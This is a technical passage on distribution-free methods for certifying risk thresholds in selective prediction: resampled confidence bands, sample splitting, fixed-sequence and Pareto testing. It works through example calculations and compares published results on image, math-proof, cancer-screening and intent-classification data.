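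A user who would never accept a risk above some level r doesn't need bounds where the risk is far higher. If the user simply computed the band over the thresholds with empirical risk up to r, the guarantee would break, because some of those thresholds would be in the set only because their counts were low by chance. Nguyen and colleagues' restricted risk resampling corrects for this by splitting δ:

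1. Spend a small part of δ on a two-sided resampled band over the whole curve, and call its margin g.
2. Take all thresholds with empirical risk up to r + 2g.
3. Spend the rest of δ on a one-sided resampled band over those thresholds only.
4. Use its bounds at the thresholds with empirical risk up to r.

The factor of 2 allows for an error of g in each direction. If the band in step 1 holds, every threshold with empirical risk at most r has true risk at most r + g. The set of thresholds with true risk at most r + g doesn't depend on the calibration data, and all of them have empirical risk at most r + 2g. The set in step 2 therefore contains this fixed set, so a margin large enough for the step 2 set is also large enough for the fixed one.

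For example, with r = 10% and g = 3 points, step 3 covers thresholds with empirical risk up to 16%. If the user runs the procedure with r − g instead of r, the true risk at the returned thresholds is also at most r, with high probability in large samples.

### How the resampled bands performed

Nguyen and colleagues compared four bounds at δ = 0.1: their finite-sample version of DKW, risk resampling, its restricted form, and the pointwise bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. Each resampled band used 1,000 draws. The restricted form allocated 0.01 of δ to the whole curve and 0.09 to the part with empirical risk up to 0.1.

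In their simulation, each observation was a batch of five correlated normal numbers, and the loss at t was the share of them at or below t. The true curve is therefore the normal distribution function, which is known exactly. Over 20,000 runs, the finite-sample bound reached its stated coverage at every sample size but was very conservative. The resampled bands reached theirs only once the sample was moderately large. The pointwise bound too often failed at some point along the curve. The resampled margins also needed larger samples to become accurate when the correlation within batches was low, which is when the losses vary least.

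They repeated the comparison on the MS-COCO photographs for four measures of error: missed objects, wrongly listed objects, the share of listed labels that were wrong, and the length of the list. The pattern was the same. The resampled bands kept the promised failure rate at moderate sample sizes, both along the whole curve and at thresholds with empirical risk up to 0.1. At larger sample sizes the measured failure rates can be misleading, because half of the 60,000 images served as the population and differed slightly from the half that supplied the calibration data.

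In the experiment with a data-dependent risk level, the pointwise bound failed too often, but the restricted band's failure rate stayed within the allowed 10%. At n = 500, the restricted band was about 0.01 wider than the pointwise bound on average. The extra width allows for choosing any threshold with empirical risk up to 0.1.

These results support resampling when each point on the curve is an average over all cases and there are several hundred of them. They don't show that a few hundred cases are enough for selective risk at low coverage, where the estimate may depend on two or three errors.

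### Where the approximation breaks

Neither band is proven to hold at any particular sample size, as Nguyen and colleagues state about their own method. The bands are least reliable where errors are few.

Like the normal approximation in SIFT, the multiplier band puts the risk at 0% at any threshold where the accepted calibration cases contain no errors, because all the contributions there are zero. Suppose the population curve in the running example went exactly through the plotted points, with a risk of 1% at t₁. Then 200 accepted cases would contain no errors in 13% of calibration draws (0.99^200). The multiplier band would therefore fail at t₁ alone more than twice as often as the 5% allowed for the whole curve.

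More errors reduce the problem but do not remove it. At the level that q = 2.23 implies, the exact binomial limit is about two errors higher than the normal limit, almost regardless of the error count. At t₃ the exact limit is 4.95%, which is 0.4 points above the multiplier band's 4.55% and close to the union bound's 5.04%. If the true risk at t₃ were just above 4.55%, 18 or fewer errors would occur about 3.7% of the time, nearly three times the 1.3% that a normal distribution gives. With ten times as many cases and errors, the normal limit would be only 0.04 points too low, against a margin of 0.5 points, which is why the band becomes valid as the sample grows.

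Resampled bands for other kinds of curve have also held less often than their nominal 95% in small samples. *Simultaneous confidence bands for cumulative hazard via exchangeable bootstrap and box calibration* (2026) found this with standard resampled bands for curves that accumulate the risk of an event over time. It tested three ways of drawing the random weights. The estimated critical value, the counterpart of q, was too low on average under all three, and most so under the one with the least variable weights. A correction that enlarged the bands helped in every setting, but often made the widest bands hold more often than necessary.

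Buja and Rolke quote a more general objection that the statistician Catherine Loader had raised to such bands in regression. She argued that a simultaneous band depends on the far tails of the distribution at each point, which resampling cannot model accurately. Buja and Rolke reply that users can see from the simulation how far out the band has to go. If intervals that each hold 99% of the time all hold together only 40% of the time, the user should give up on a stringent simultaneous guarantee and report the weaker one. This reply helps with long lists of nearly independent thresholds, but not at t₁, where q is moderate and the normal approximation is wrong because there are only two errors.

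### Repairing the strict end of the curve

Sesia and Svetnik set a minimum count of 15 selected patients. Below it, their pointwise bounds switch to a finite-sample formula that combines a variance-based inequality for the share of patients selected who have the event with an exact lower limit on the share selected. In the band, correcting this formula for the number of thresholds would make it useless, so they set the bound to 100% at thresholds that select fewer than 15 patients and never choose those thresholds.

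Requiring at least 15 accepted cases loses nothing at a 5% target, because even an exact pointwise bound needs at least 59. But the band can have zero width if the accepted cases include no errors. At the 10% risk Sesia and Svetnik targeted, 15 patients include no events 21% of the time. Their band still met its intended failure rate in simulations with 1,000 calibration patients, though these checked the risk only at the chosen threshold, not across the whole band. When errors are rare, a minimum on the expected number of errors, set from an earlier batch of cases, gives better protection.

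Another fix is to keep the exact binomial distribution and use resampling only to measure the overlap between thresholds. Buja and Rolke prefer families in which every interval has the same pointwise level, and the Clopper–Pearson bounds form such a family. In the example, q = 2.23 corresponds to a pointwise level of 1.3%, compared with 1% for a union bound over five thresholds. Clopper–Pearson bounds at 1.3% are 4.0% at t₁ and 4.95% at t₃, so t₃ still passes and no bound is zero. With all 801 thresholds, the level would be about 0.5% and the bound at t₃ would be 5.3%, compared with 6.6% under the union bound.

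The combined method still has no finite-sample proof, because the level depends on estimated correlations. But with five thresholds, a bad estimate can do only limited harm. If each exact bound fails at most 1.3% of the time, the chance that any of the five fails is at most 6.5%, whatever the correlations are. With 801 thresholds, the same calculation gives a limit above 100%, so the guarantee depends entirely on the resampling.

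When a result is this close to the target, the number of draws also matters. With 1,000 draws, q varies from run to run by about 0.06, which moves the combined bound at t₃ by about 0.06 points. That is more than the bound's 0.05-point margin below 5%. With 10,000 draws, the variation in q falls to about 0.02. The user should fix the number of draws and the random seed before running the procedure, because rerunning it until t₃ passes would be another choice made after seeing the data.

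## Certifying a threshold without a band

A user who will deploy only one threshold doesn't need bounds at the others. Sample splitting and fixed-sequence testing both certify a threshold with an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound at the full level δ, however many thresholds the user considers. Sample splitting leaves less data for the bound, and fixed-sequence testing requires choosing the test order and target risk in advance.

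### Sample splitting

The user chooses on one part of the calibration data and certifies on the other:

1. Divide the labelled cases at random into a choosing part and a certifying part.
2. Draw the curve on the choosing part and pick a threshold for any reason.
3. In the certifying part, count the accepted cases and the errors at that threshold only, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound at level δ.
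4. Put the threshold into use if the bound is at or below the target. Otherwise certify nothing.

This is valid because the certifying cases are independent of the choosing part, so the threshold t̂ chosen from that part can be treated as fixed in advance. By the pointwise guarantee, the bound then falls below R(t̂) with probability at most δ. This limit holds for every threshold the choosing part could have produced, so it also holds on average over them.

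The guarantee limits how often the user certifies an unsafe threshold, but not the share of certificates that are false. If the choosing part of the data always led to a threshold with a true risk of 6%, the user would rarely certify it at a 5% target, but every certificate issued would be false.

### When halving the data beats a union bound

Suppose a threshold accepts m cases in the full calibration data. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a union bound over K thresholds adds √(ln(K/δ)/(2m)) to the empirical risk. A certifying half has only m/2 accepted cases but needs no correction, so it adds √(ln(1/δ)/m). The second margin is smaller when

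2 ln(1/δ) < ln(K/δ), which means K > 1/δ

At δ = 0.05, splitting the data in half beats the union bound once the list has more than 20 thresholds. If the user certifies on a share f of the data, splitting is better when the number of thresholds K exceeds (1/δ)^((1−f)/f). That means at least four thresholds when 70% of the data is used for certification, and more than 8,000 when only 25% is.

With Hoeffding's inequality, the union bound appears to widen the margin by a smaller factor than it does, because Hoeffding's margin is far too wide at δ = 0.05 and less so at stricter levels. Under a normal approximation, the break-even is five thresholds, since the multiplier of 2.33 for a 1% level is √2 times the multiplier of 1.64 for a 5% level. With exact binomial bounds and the error rates of the running example, the break-even is about seven thresholds at t₃ and eight at t₂.

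The table below assumes that a certifying half of 500 cases contains exactly half the accepted cases and half the errors of the full data. The last column gives the probability that the bound passes the 5% target if the true risk equals the empirical risk.

| Threshold | Errors / accepted in the certifying half | Bound | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 1/100 | 4.7% | 74% |
| t₂ | 4/200 | 4.5% | 63% |
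| t₃ | 9/300 | 5.2% | 45% |
| t₄ | 20/400 | 7.2% | 4% |
| t₅ | 40/500 | 10.3% | under 0.1% |

A user who chose t₃ on the first half gets a bound of 5.2% and can't certify t₃. A user who chose t₂ gets a bound of 4.5% and can operate at 40% coverage. The grid band over five thresholds also certifies t₂ but not t₃, so the two methods give the same result at K = 5. With 100 thresholds, the grid band certifies none of the five, while the split's results don't change.

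### Choosing well on the first part

A poor choice of threshold on the first part doesn't invalidate the certificate, but it can leave the user without one. The user therefore needs a safety margin. One way to get it is to choose the most lenient threshold whose bound would pass if the certifying part had the same error rate as the first. In the example, this rule picks t₂. Choosing the highest coverage at which the empirical risk meets the target would instead pick t₄, which has an empirical risk of exactly 5% and only a 4% chance of passing.

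How large the margin should be depends on what happens if certification fails. At t₃, a 45% chance of 60% coverage gives an average certified coverage of 27%. At t₂, a 63% chance of 40% coverage gives 25%. A user who could easily collect more data after a failure might prefer t₃, while one who needs a certificate now would take t₂.

Putting more cases in the certifying part helps because choosing a threshold usually needs less precision than certifying it. With 300 cases for choosing and 700 for certifying, t₃ would have about 420 accepted cases and 13 errors in the certifying part. The bound would then be 4.9%, and the chance of passing would rise from 45% to about 62%. But the curve used for choosing would be noisier. About 180 of its 300 cases would be accepted at t₃, so the empirical risk there would have a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

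The user can also carry several candidates into the certifying part and divide δ among them, but at these sample sizes correcting for even two candidates can change the result. With δ/2 each, the bound at t₂ in the certifying half rises from 4.5% to 5.04%, so neither t₂ nor t₃ passes.

### How users spoil a split

One mistake is to try new random splits until one passes. For example, t₄ has 40 errors in 800 accepted cases, an error rate of exactly 5%, so the data don't support certifying it at a 5% target. Yet about 0.7% of random halves of the data have few enough errors at t₄ to pass. A script that tried 100 splits would find a passing one about half the time, and a script that kept trying would eventually find one. The user should therefore fix the split, including the random seed, before running anything.

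Another mistake is to change the threshold after seeing the results on the certifying half. Suppose t₃ fails at 5.2% and the user moves to t₂, which passes at 4.5%. If both thresholds were unsafe, the probability of a false certificate could reach 2δ, because the user had two chances of getting one. Testing the new threshold on fresh labelled cases would solve this, since both halves could then serve as the choosing data.

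Choosing a new threshold for each of several targets and testing all the thresholds on the same certifying part causes the same problem, according to *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*.

### Splitting and a grid band on the same problems

That paper also compares the two approaches on real data, using its system, CovCal. A language model writes 32 solutions to each math problem. A second model, the autoformalizer, translates the most common answers into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. CovCal accepts a proved answer only if three scores are high enough: the share of the 32 solutions whose answer became a well-formed Lean statement, the share whose answer has a proof, and the proved answer's lead over the strongest unresolved alternative. Each score has five possible cutoffs, so the grid of cutoff combinations has 125 cells.

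The data are 378 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition questions, divided into 76 for development, 151 for calibration and 151 for testing. The target risk was 15% and δ was 0.05. The grid band tests all 125 cells on the calibration problems, each at level 0.0004. Choose-then-certify, the paper's version of sample splitting, picks one cell on the development problems and tests it on the calibration problems at level 0.05. The experiment used 20 random partitions of the problems and three autoformalizers.

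| Autoformalizer | Problems with at least one proof | Partitions certified by the grid band | Partitions certified by choose-then-certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28% | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 79% | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 64% | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The numbers of accepted cases explain the first row. At level 0.0004, certifying a risk of 15% requires at least 49 accepted problems with no errors. Only about 42 of the 151 calibration problems would have had any proof, so the grid band would usually have failed even if every proved answer had been correct. At level 0.05, 19 accepted problems with no errors are enough. In one partition, a cell accepted 35 problems with one error. Its bound was 25.7% with the correction and would have been 12.9% without it.

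Choose-then-certify also had 76 more labelled problems, so the two methods weren't compared on equal data. Giving those problems to the band would probably not have changed the first row much. The band would then have needed 49 accepted problems without an error or 64 with one, and only about 63 of the 227 would have had a proof.

The Goedel provers are specialised for formal proof. With the 8B version, the band accepted about 48% of the test problems, and 98% of those answers were correct. The larger 32B version wrote well-formed statements about as often, but the fixed set of proof tactics proved fewer of them, so both methods certified less often.

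Choose-then-certify failed eight times with the weaker autoformalizer, and some of these failures may come from how it chooses a cell. It picks the cell with the highest coverage among those with a development error of at most 15%. This rule leaves no safety margin, and the development set has only 76 problems.

These counts measure how much the result depends on the partition. The 20 partitions are not independent experiments, because they all reuse the same 378 problems and proofs. With the weaker autoformalizer, choose-then-certify certified a threshold in 12 partitions. In those 12, it accepted about 21% of the test problems, and 93% of the accepted answers were correct. The upper bound on risk computed from the test problems averaged about 19%, above the 15% target. But the bound rests on about 32 accepted problems, so it doesn't show that the true risk is above the target.

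Splitting does not help when too few cases are accepted. On the 199 hardest problems, with 80 used for calibration and a 10% target, neither method certified a threshold. Even at level 0.05, a 10% target requires at least 29 accepted problems with no errors, and only about 18 of the 80 would have had a proof.

### Fixed-sequence testing

If the user moves from t₃ to t₂ after t₃ fails, the total failure probability grows. It stays at δ if the user decides beforehand to test t₂ first and to test t₃ only if t₂ passes. Fixed-sequence testing extends this procedure to any number of thresholds and can use all the calibration data for certification.

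The method comes from clinical trials. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, brought it to machine learning as part of a general framework, in which each setting of a model gives a hypothesis that its risk is above the target, and rejecting the hypothesis certifies the setting. For selective risk the steps are:

1. Fix the target α and list the thresholds in an order that doesn't depend on the calibration labels, usually from strictest to most lenient.
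2. At the first threshold, compute the p-value, which is the probability of k or fewer errors in m accepted cases if the true risk were exactly α.
3. If the p-value is at most δ, certify the threshold and go on to the next one.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails. Certify nothing after it.

A p-value of at most δ is equivalent to a Clopper–Pearson bound of at most α. In the running example, with all 1,000 cases and a 5% target, the sequence runs as follows:

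| Threshold | Errors / accepted | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 2/200 | 0.23% | certified |
| t₂ | 8/400 | 0.17% | certified |
| t₃ | 18/600 | 1.1% | certified |
| t₄ | 40/800 | 54% | fails, testing stops |
| t₅ | 80/1,000 | not computed | not certified |

The user can operate at t₃ with 60% coverage, whereas the five-threshold grid band and the halved sample both reached only 40%. The certificate guarantees the 5% risk target but not the tighter pointwise bound of 4.4%.

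A threshold is unsafe if its true risk is above α. The proof depends only on u, the first unsafe threshold in the order. The population and the order determine u, so it is the same for every calibration sample, and the probability that it passes is at most δ. The procedure reaches later thresholds only if u passes, so the probability of certifying any unsafe threshold is also at most δ.

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) write out the same argument in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*. It makes no assumption about how the counts at different thresholds are related, and it doesn't require the true risk to fall as the threshold rises. A curve that rises in places affects only how far the sequence gets. The bisection search in SGR differs because the thresholds it visits depend on the errors.

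The proof also shows that the method can use nearly all of δ. The probability of a false certificate is exactly the probability that u passes, which is close to δ if the risk at u is just above the target. With a union bound, the probability of a false certificate is typically far below δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that a related method, which passes δ along a graph of settings, is similarly tight. In 1,000 random splits of an image data set at δ = 10%, the measured risks exceeded their targets about 10% of the time.

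The practical gain over a union bound varies. In one paper's experiment, which labeled photographs so that at most half the listed labels would be wrong, the median list had six labels with fixed-sequence testing and five with the Bonferroni correction. The best uniform bound derived in the paper also gave five, and it remained very conservative until the calibration set reached about 100,000 cases. The paper suggests that testing does better because it solves an easier problem than bounding the whole curve.

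*Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) uses the method to lengthen a list of recommendations until the test fails. Sesia and Svetnik use it to select cancer patients.

### Where the sequence stops too early

Adding thresholds does not use up any of δ, so the user might list many. Suppose each threshold accepts one more calibration case than the last, and the errors between the five original thresholds are evenly spread. A sequence that starts at 100 accepted cases would then reach about 645, a coverage of roughly 64% instead of 60%.

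A fine list is useful only if the first tests in the sequence pass. Certifying 5% requires at least 59 accepted cases, so a user might start there. But if one of the two errors among the 200 most confident cases is at rank 12, as assumed earlier, the first test includes one error in 59 cases. The bound is 7.8%, which exceeds 5%, so the sequence stops and the user certifies nothing, even though the data would support 64% coverage.

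The first test often fails when few cases are accepted. If the true risk among the most confident cases is 1%, a first test at 59 accepted cases fails 45% of the time, because a single error is enough to fail it. The failure rate falls to 26% at 100 accepted cases and 5% at 200. The list should therefore include only thresholds the user might use.

On ImageNet, with a 15% target and δ = 0.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. With 25 accepted images, the test passes if there is at most one error. A user can set this minimum from an earlier batch or from unlabelled cases, so the list of thresholds is still fixed before the test.

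Noise can also stop the sequence further along. Suppose that in the running example five of the eight errors above t₂ had fallen among the 200 most confident cases, with the totals at t₂ and t₃ unchanged. The bound at t₁ would be 5.2% instead of 3.1%, so the sequence would stop there and certify nothing, although t₂ and t₃ would both pass. Each extra threshold adds another chance of this, so a coarse list of thresholds is safer when errors are few.

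One remedy is to start the sequence at several points and divide δ among the starts. In the running example, the p-value at t₃ is 1.1%, so t₃ would still pass with up to four starts, each at a level of at least 1.25%, but not with five.

A better remedy for a single chain is the fallback procedure. Each threshold gets its own share of δ. A threshold that passes hands its whole share on to the next one, and a threshold that fails keeps its share, but testing continues. With shares of 0.01 for t₁, 0.01 for t₂ and 0.03 for t₃, the example with the noisy start goes as follows:

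- t₁ fails at level 0.01 and hands nothing on.
- t₂ has a p-value of 0.17% and passes at its own level of 0.01.
- t₃ now has a level of 0.04 and passes with a p-value of 1.1%.

The user can still operate at 60% coverage. With the original counts, t₁ and t₂ both pass, so t₃ is tested at the full 0.05 level. A threshold that only narrowly passes the ordinary test may no longer be certified if it comes after a failure.

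The procedure is valid because the shares never add up to more than δ. The levels that the unsafe thresholds would have if every safe threshold had passed therefore also add up to at most δ. Until an unsafe threshold passes, no unsafe threshold can have a higher level than it would in that case. A union bound over the unsafe thresholds then limits the probability of certifying any of them to δ.

When the safe settings lie in the middle of the list, with unsafe ones on either side, a single sequence that begins at either end starts on an unsafe setting and usually stops there. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated such a V-shaped risk with 5,000 cases and 1,000 settings. At a 10% target, none of their valid methods certified any setting, while the invalid rule of trusting the empirical risk selected one well past the centre. At a 20% target, fixed-sequence testing and the Bonferroni correction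 reached the same point, but the uniform bound still certified nothing.

### Learning the order from a split

With one confidence score, the natural order for testing thresholds is from strictest to most lenient. CovCal's 125 cells have no such order because three cutoffs vary independently. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) makes the same point about large families of settings and notes that fixed-sequence testing certifies few settings if the order is poor.

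Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed using one part of the data to learn the order and the other to run the tests. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues developed this into Pareto Testing, which works as follows:

1. On the first part, estimate every quantity that matters, such as risk and coverage, for each setting.
2. Keep only the Pareto frontier, meaning the settings that no other setting beats on every quantity.
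3. Compute the p-value of each remaining setting on the first part, and order the settings from the smallest p-value to the largest.
4. Run fixed-sequence testing in that order on the second part, at level δ.
5. Choose any certified setting.

Given the first part, the order is fixed and the second part is new data, so the proof for a fixed order applies unchanged. In the running example with two equal halves, the p-values on the first half are 2.6% for t₂, 3.7% for t₁ and 6.5% for t₃. The learned order therefore starts at t₂ instead of t₁, which lowers the risk of stopping at the first threshold for lack of accepted cases. If the second half has the same counts, t₂ and t₁ pass and t₃ fails. The user then gets 40% coverage, compared with 60% for the natural order on all 1,000 cases, so learning the order isn't worth half the data when there is only a single score.

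The method is more useful when there are many settings. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested it on BERT, a language model, for five text-classification tasks, using 6,480 combinations of settings that controlled how much of the model's computation to skip. The goal was to save as much computation as possible while limiting the loss in accuracy, with δ = 0.1. Choosing the setting that used the least computation among those that met the limit on the calibration data broke the limit more than 10% of the time, and so did scanning uncorrected p-values. All the corrected methods stayed below 10%, and Pareto Testing saved the most computation among them. Ordering all settings by p-value alone saved less, because it ignores differences in computation between settings that are about equally accurate.

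They also tested selective prediction, limiting the accuracy loss among answered cases while trying to minimize both computation and the number of cases handed over. Pareto Testing gave a wider range of certified trade-offs than ordering by p-value alone. This advantage comes from choosing among many settings, so it is not evidence for using the method on a single risk-coverage curve.

### Searching further after certification

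Certification and selection can also alternate. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) certify a safe threshold, then search a little beyond it on fresh data. They begin by showing that LEC, which takes the most lenient threshold whose error count meets a simple inequality, can exceed its risk target. In their exact counterexample with 25 calibration cases, LEC's average risk is 20.8% at a 20% target.

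The new method uses the loss that Angelopoulos uses for selective risk, lowered by α, so the average now has to be at most zero. The labelled data serve three purposes in turn:

1. A selection part supplies 20 candidate thresholds.
2. A certification part bounds the average loss at all 20 with a union bound. The method picks the threshold whose bound is furthest below zero. This threshold is the anchor, and the distance below zero is its margin η.
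3. A calibration part supplies the final threshold. The method looks at no more than h cases beyond the anchor, and takes the most lenient threshold at which the total loss is still at most zero.

In the worst case, every newly accepted answer is wrong and has loss 1 − α. A new case falls among the next h ranks with probability at most h/(n + 1), where n is the size of the calibration part. The search therefore adds at most (1 − α)h/(n + 1) to the average loss, and h must be small enough that the anchor's margin covers this increase. The formula also reduces the margin to allow for calibration samples in which the anchor itself doesn't pass.

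The margin is small at a strict target. In the running example, if the true risk at t₂ is 2%, the margin is 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.012. Even if the user knew this margin exactly and had all 1,000 cases left for the last step, h would be only 10, which adds one percentage point of coverage.

The experiments used three question sets, four language models and five targets from 5% to 30%. Each of the 100 repetitions divided the data into 10% for selection, 35% for certification, 25% for calibration and 30% for testing. On CommonsenseQA, with Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% target, the search raised the share of answered questions from 67% at the anchor to 78%, while the error rate rose from 5.4% to 7.8%. On TriviaQA, the same model had a much smaller margin, and the share rose only from 37% to 39%.

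The guarantee is also weaker than the other methods' guarantees, because the certification step limits only the risk averaged over the final calibration sample. Versions of Learn then Test, which limit the risk at the chosen threshold with high probability, answered more questions than the newer method in 51 of the 60 combinations of question set, model and target, and tied in three. A user who calibrates once therefore has little reason to prefer the newer method.

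## What each method costs on the same data

All the methods so far can run on the 1,000 labelled cases of the running example. For each method, the table gives the upper bound on selective risk at each of the five thresholds, with δ = 0.05, and the largest coverage certified at the 5% target.

| Method | 200 accepted | 400 accepted | 600 accepted | 800 accepted | 1,000 accepted | Coverage at a 5% target |
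|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise bound | 3.1% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 6.5% | 9.6% | 60%, no guarantee |
| Fixed order of tests | pass | pass | pass | fail | not tested | 60% |
| Multiplier band, five thresholds | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.55% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 60%, approximate |
| Grid of five | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.04% | 7.1% | 10.2% | 40% |
| One threshold on a half sample | 4.7% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 40% |
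| Grid of 100 | 5.9% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 11.2% | none |
| DKW ratio | 28.6% | 14.3% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 12.8% | none |

The half-sample row again assumes an exactly even split. In the last row, coverage is 100% by definition, so the user can drop the lower limit on coverage, which reduces the bound for 1,000 accepted cases to 12.3%.

The grid of 100 misses the target by half a percentage point at t₂. The DKW band is far above the target. Its bound at t₃ would be 7.7% even if the system had made no errors there. No method reaches 80% coverage, because the empirical risk at t₄ equals the target. Dividing δ differently would not change this, since *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) proves that a Clopper–Pearson upper bound at any level up to one half is never below the empirical rate.

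The pointwise rule and the fixed order of tests both end at 60% coverage because every threshold that passes comes before every threshold that fails. If t₂ had failed and t₃ had passed, the pointwise rule would still have chosen t₃, but the fixed order would have stopped at t₁. On these data the guarantee does not reduce coverage, provided the user chose the order and the target beforehand.

A method can do better on one data set than it would on average. Suppose the population curve ran exactly through the plotted points and the user drew many new calibration sets of 1,000 cases. The fixed order would certify t₃ in about 70% of them, the grid of five in 47%, the grid of 100 in 14%, and the DKW band in none. A half sample would certify t₃ in 45%, even if the user always picked t₃ on the other half.

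The bands are wide, but they let the user choose the target after seeing the data. The grid of 100 certifies t₃ at a target of 6.1% and t₄ at 8.1%, whereas a fixed order of tests would certify t₄ only if the user had set the target at 8.1% in advance.

### Low-risk cancer patients

Sesia and Svetnik compared the same kinds of method on simulated patients, so they could check the true outcomes. They started with the records of 7,000 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer in a US database of oncology practices. They fitted one model to the time until an adverse event and another to the time when follow-up ends, then drew simulated times from both. Each of 100 repetitions used 5,000 patients for training, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 as the cohort to screen.

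The task was to select as many patients as possible while keeping the share of selected patients who have an event within a set number of months at or below 10%, with δ = 0.1. A selected patient corresponds to an accepted case, and an event to an error. The pointwise rule and the multiplier band used 200 thresholds. The fixed-order method ran two sequences, each at level 0.05, starting at predicted survival probabilities of 90% and 95%.

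| Method | Average selected, 2 months | Estimated failure rate | Average selected, 3 months | Repetitions with any selection, 3 months | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rule | 704 | 14% | 303 | 89% | 19% |
| Fixed order of tests | 601 | 5% | 126 | 46% | 6% |
| Multiplier band | 548 | 4% | 72 | 42% | 0% |
| Best rule, using the true probabilities | 840 | | 538 | | |

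The failure rate is the estimated probability that the true event rate among selected patients exceeds 10%, excluding repetitions in which a method selected nobody. Counting those repetitions as non-failures lowers the pointwise rule's failure rate at three months from 19% to about 17%, still well above the allowed failure rate of 10%.

At three months, the fixed order provided its guarantee but selected fewer than half as many patients as the pointwise rule, mostly because it selected nobody in more than half the repetitions. When it did select someone, it selected about 270 patients on average, against 340 for the pointwise rule. A stricter δ reduced the number further. The fixed order selected 83 patients on average at δ = 0.05, compared with 177 at δ = 0.2.

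The pointwise rule can do worse than 19%. At six months hardly any group of patients meets the target, so the thresholds that pass do so mostly by chance. The rule selected someone in only 11 repetitions, and the true event rate was estimated to be above 10% in all of them. When Sesia and Svetnik replaced the well-fitting survival model with a gradient-boosting model that fitted the simulated data less well, the rule selected someone in 51% of repetitions at three months. The estimated failure rate among those repetitions rose to 55%, or about 28% of all repetitions.

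Fixed-order testing loses its lead over the band when calibration data are scarce. With 100 calibration patients instead of 1,000, the averages were:

| Method | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rule | 425 | 202 |
| Multiplier band | 267 | 133 |
| Fixed order of tests | 182 | 44 |

With so few patients, noise often stops fixed-order testing early, while a band can skip a bad threshold and use a later one. The band's larger selections are not entirely safe, though, because the normal approximation is poor at this sample size. At three months, the band's estimated failure rate was 30% among repetitions with a selection, or about 12% of all repetitions. For the fixed order, the rates were 26% and 4%.

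The original patient records show the same reversal. With a gradient-boosting model and 1,000 calibration patients, the fixed order selected 346 people at three months and the band selected 195. With a random forest at six months, when few patients qualify, the fixed order selected nobody in any of the 100 random splits, while the band selected 16 people on average. A user who expects only a few thresholds to pass, and only narrowly, therefore has a reason to prefer a band even if the target is fixed.

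### Nine bounds for stored responses

In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, Abhinaba Basu studies a digital assistant that stores responses to common requests. A small classifier predicts the type of each request. If its confidence is high enough, the assistant gives the stored response. Otherwise, the assistant passes the request to a large language model.

The comparison uses four data sets, each split once at random into calibration and test halves:

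- MASSIVE, with 1,102 requests of 8 kinds, of which 549 served for calibration.
- NyayaBench v2, with 280 requests of 20 kinds, of which 134 served for calibration. The classifier gets 44% of these wrong.
- CLINC-150, with 11,250 calibration cases, and Banking77, with 6,468. For both, Basu simulated the confidence scores to match published accuracy figures.

The risk in this study is the share of all requests that get a wrong stored response (k/n), not the share of stored responses that are wrong (k/m). Dividing a target for this risk by the coverage gives the equivalent target for selective risk. If a method certifies 18.5% coverage at a 10% target, up to 54% of the stored responses could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. In the running example, ordered tests of this risk at 5% would reach about 79% coverage, compared with 64% for selective risk with an equally fine list of thresholds.

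The table shows each method's coverage on the test half at the threshold it certified, with 100 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.1. "Ordered" means testing the thresholds in a fixed order from strictest to most lenient, and "union" means using a Bonferroni correction.

| Bound | MASSIVE, 5% target | MASSIVE, 10% | NyayaBench, 10% | NyayaBench, 20% | CLINC-150, 5% | Banking77, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
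| Hoeffding, union | none | 73.8% | none | 14.4% | 74.1% | 52.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein, union | 6.0% | 79.6% | none | 3.4% | not listed | not listed |
| Hoeffding, ordered | 51.5% | 94.0% | 3.4% | 26.0% | 79.0% | 59.2% |
| Empirical Bernstein, ordered | 67.3% | 94.0% | 3.4% | 23.3% | not listed | not listed |
| Clopper–Pearson, ordered | 83.9% | 100% | 18.5% | 32.9% | 82.2% | 64.0% |
| Betting, ordered | 83.9% | 96.0% | 18.5% | 41.1% | 85.7% | 65.5% |
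| PAC-Bayes | 70.5% | 94.0% | 14.4% | 26.0% | 79.0% | 59.2% |
| Wasserstein | none | 62.7% | none | 12.3% | 66.8% | 43.4% |
| CVaR | none | none | none | none | none | none |

The PAC-Bayes bound starts from a guess at the risk and widens when the data differ from that guess. On NyayaBench, the guess comes from MASSIVE. The Wasserstein bound adds one percentage point to the Hoeffding margin to allow for a change in the mix of requests after calibration. CVaR limits the average loss among the worst fifth of requests, which is a much stricter requirement. Its margin is the Hoeffding margin divided by 0.2, or about 40 points on MASSIVE, so it could not have certified any of the targets.

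Both the inequality and the correction for many thresholds affect how much coverage a bound allows. On MASSIVE, replacing the union bound with ordered tests shrinks the Hoeffding margin from 7.9 points to 4.6 and raises coverage at a 10% target from 73.8% to 94.0%. At a 5% target, keeping ordered tests but replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact binomial bound raises coverage from 51.5% to 83.9%. On CLINC-150, which has over 11,000 calibration cases, the two changes together raise coverage by only about eight points.

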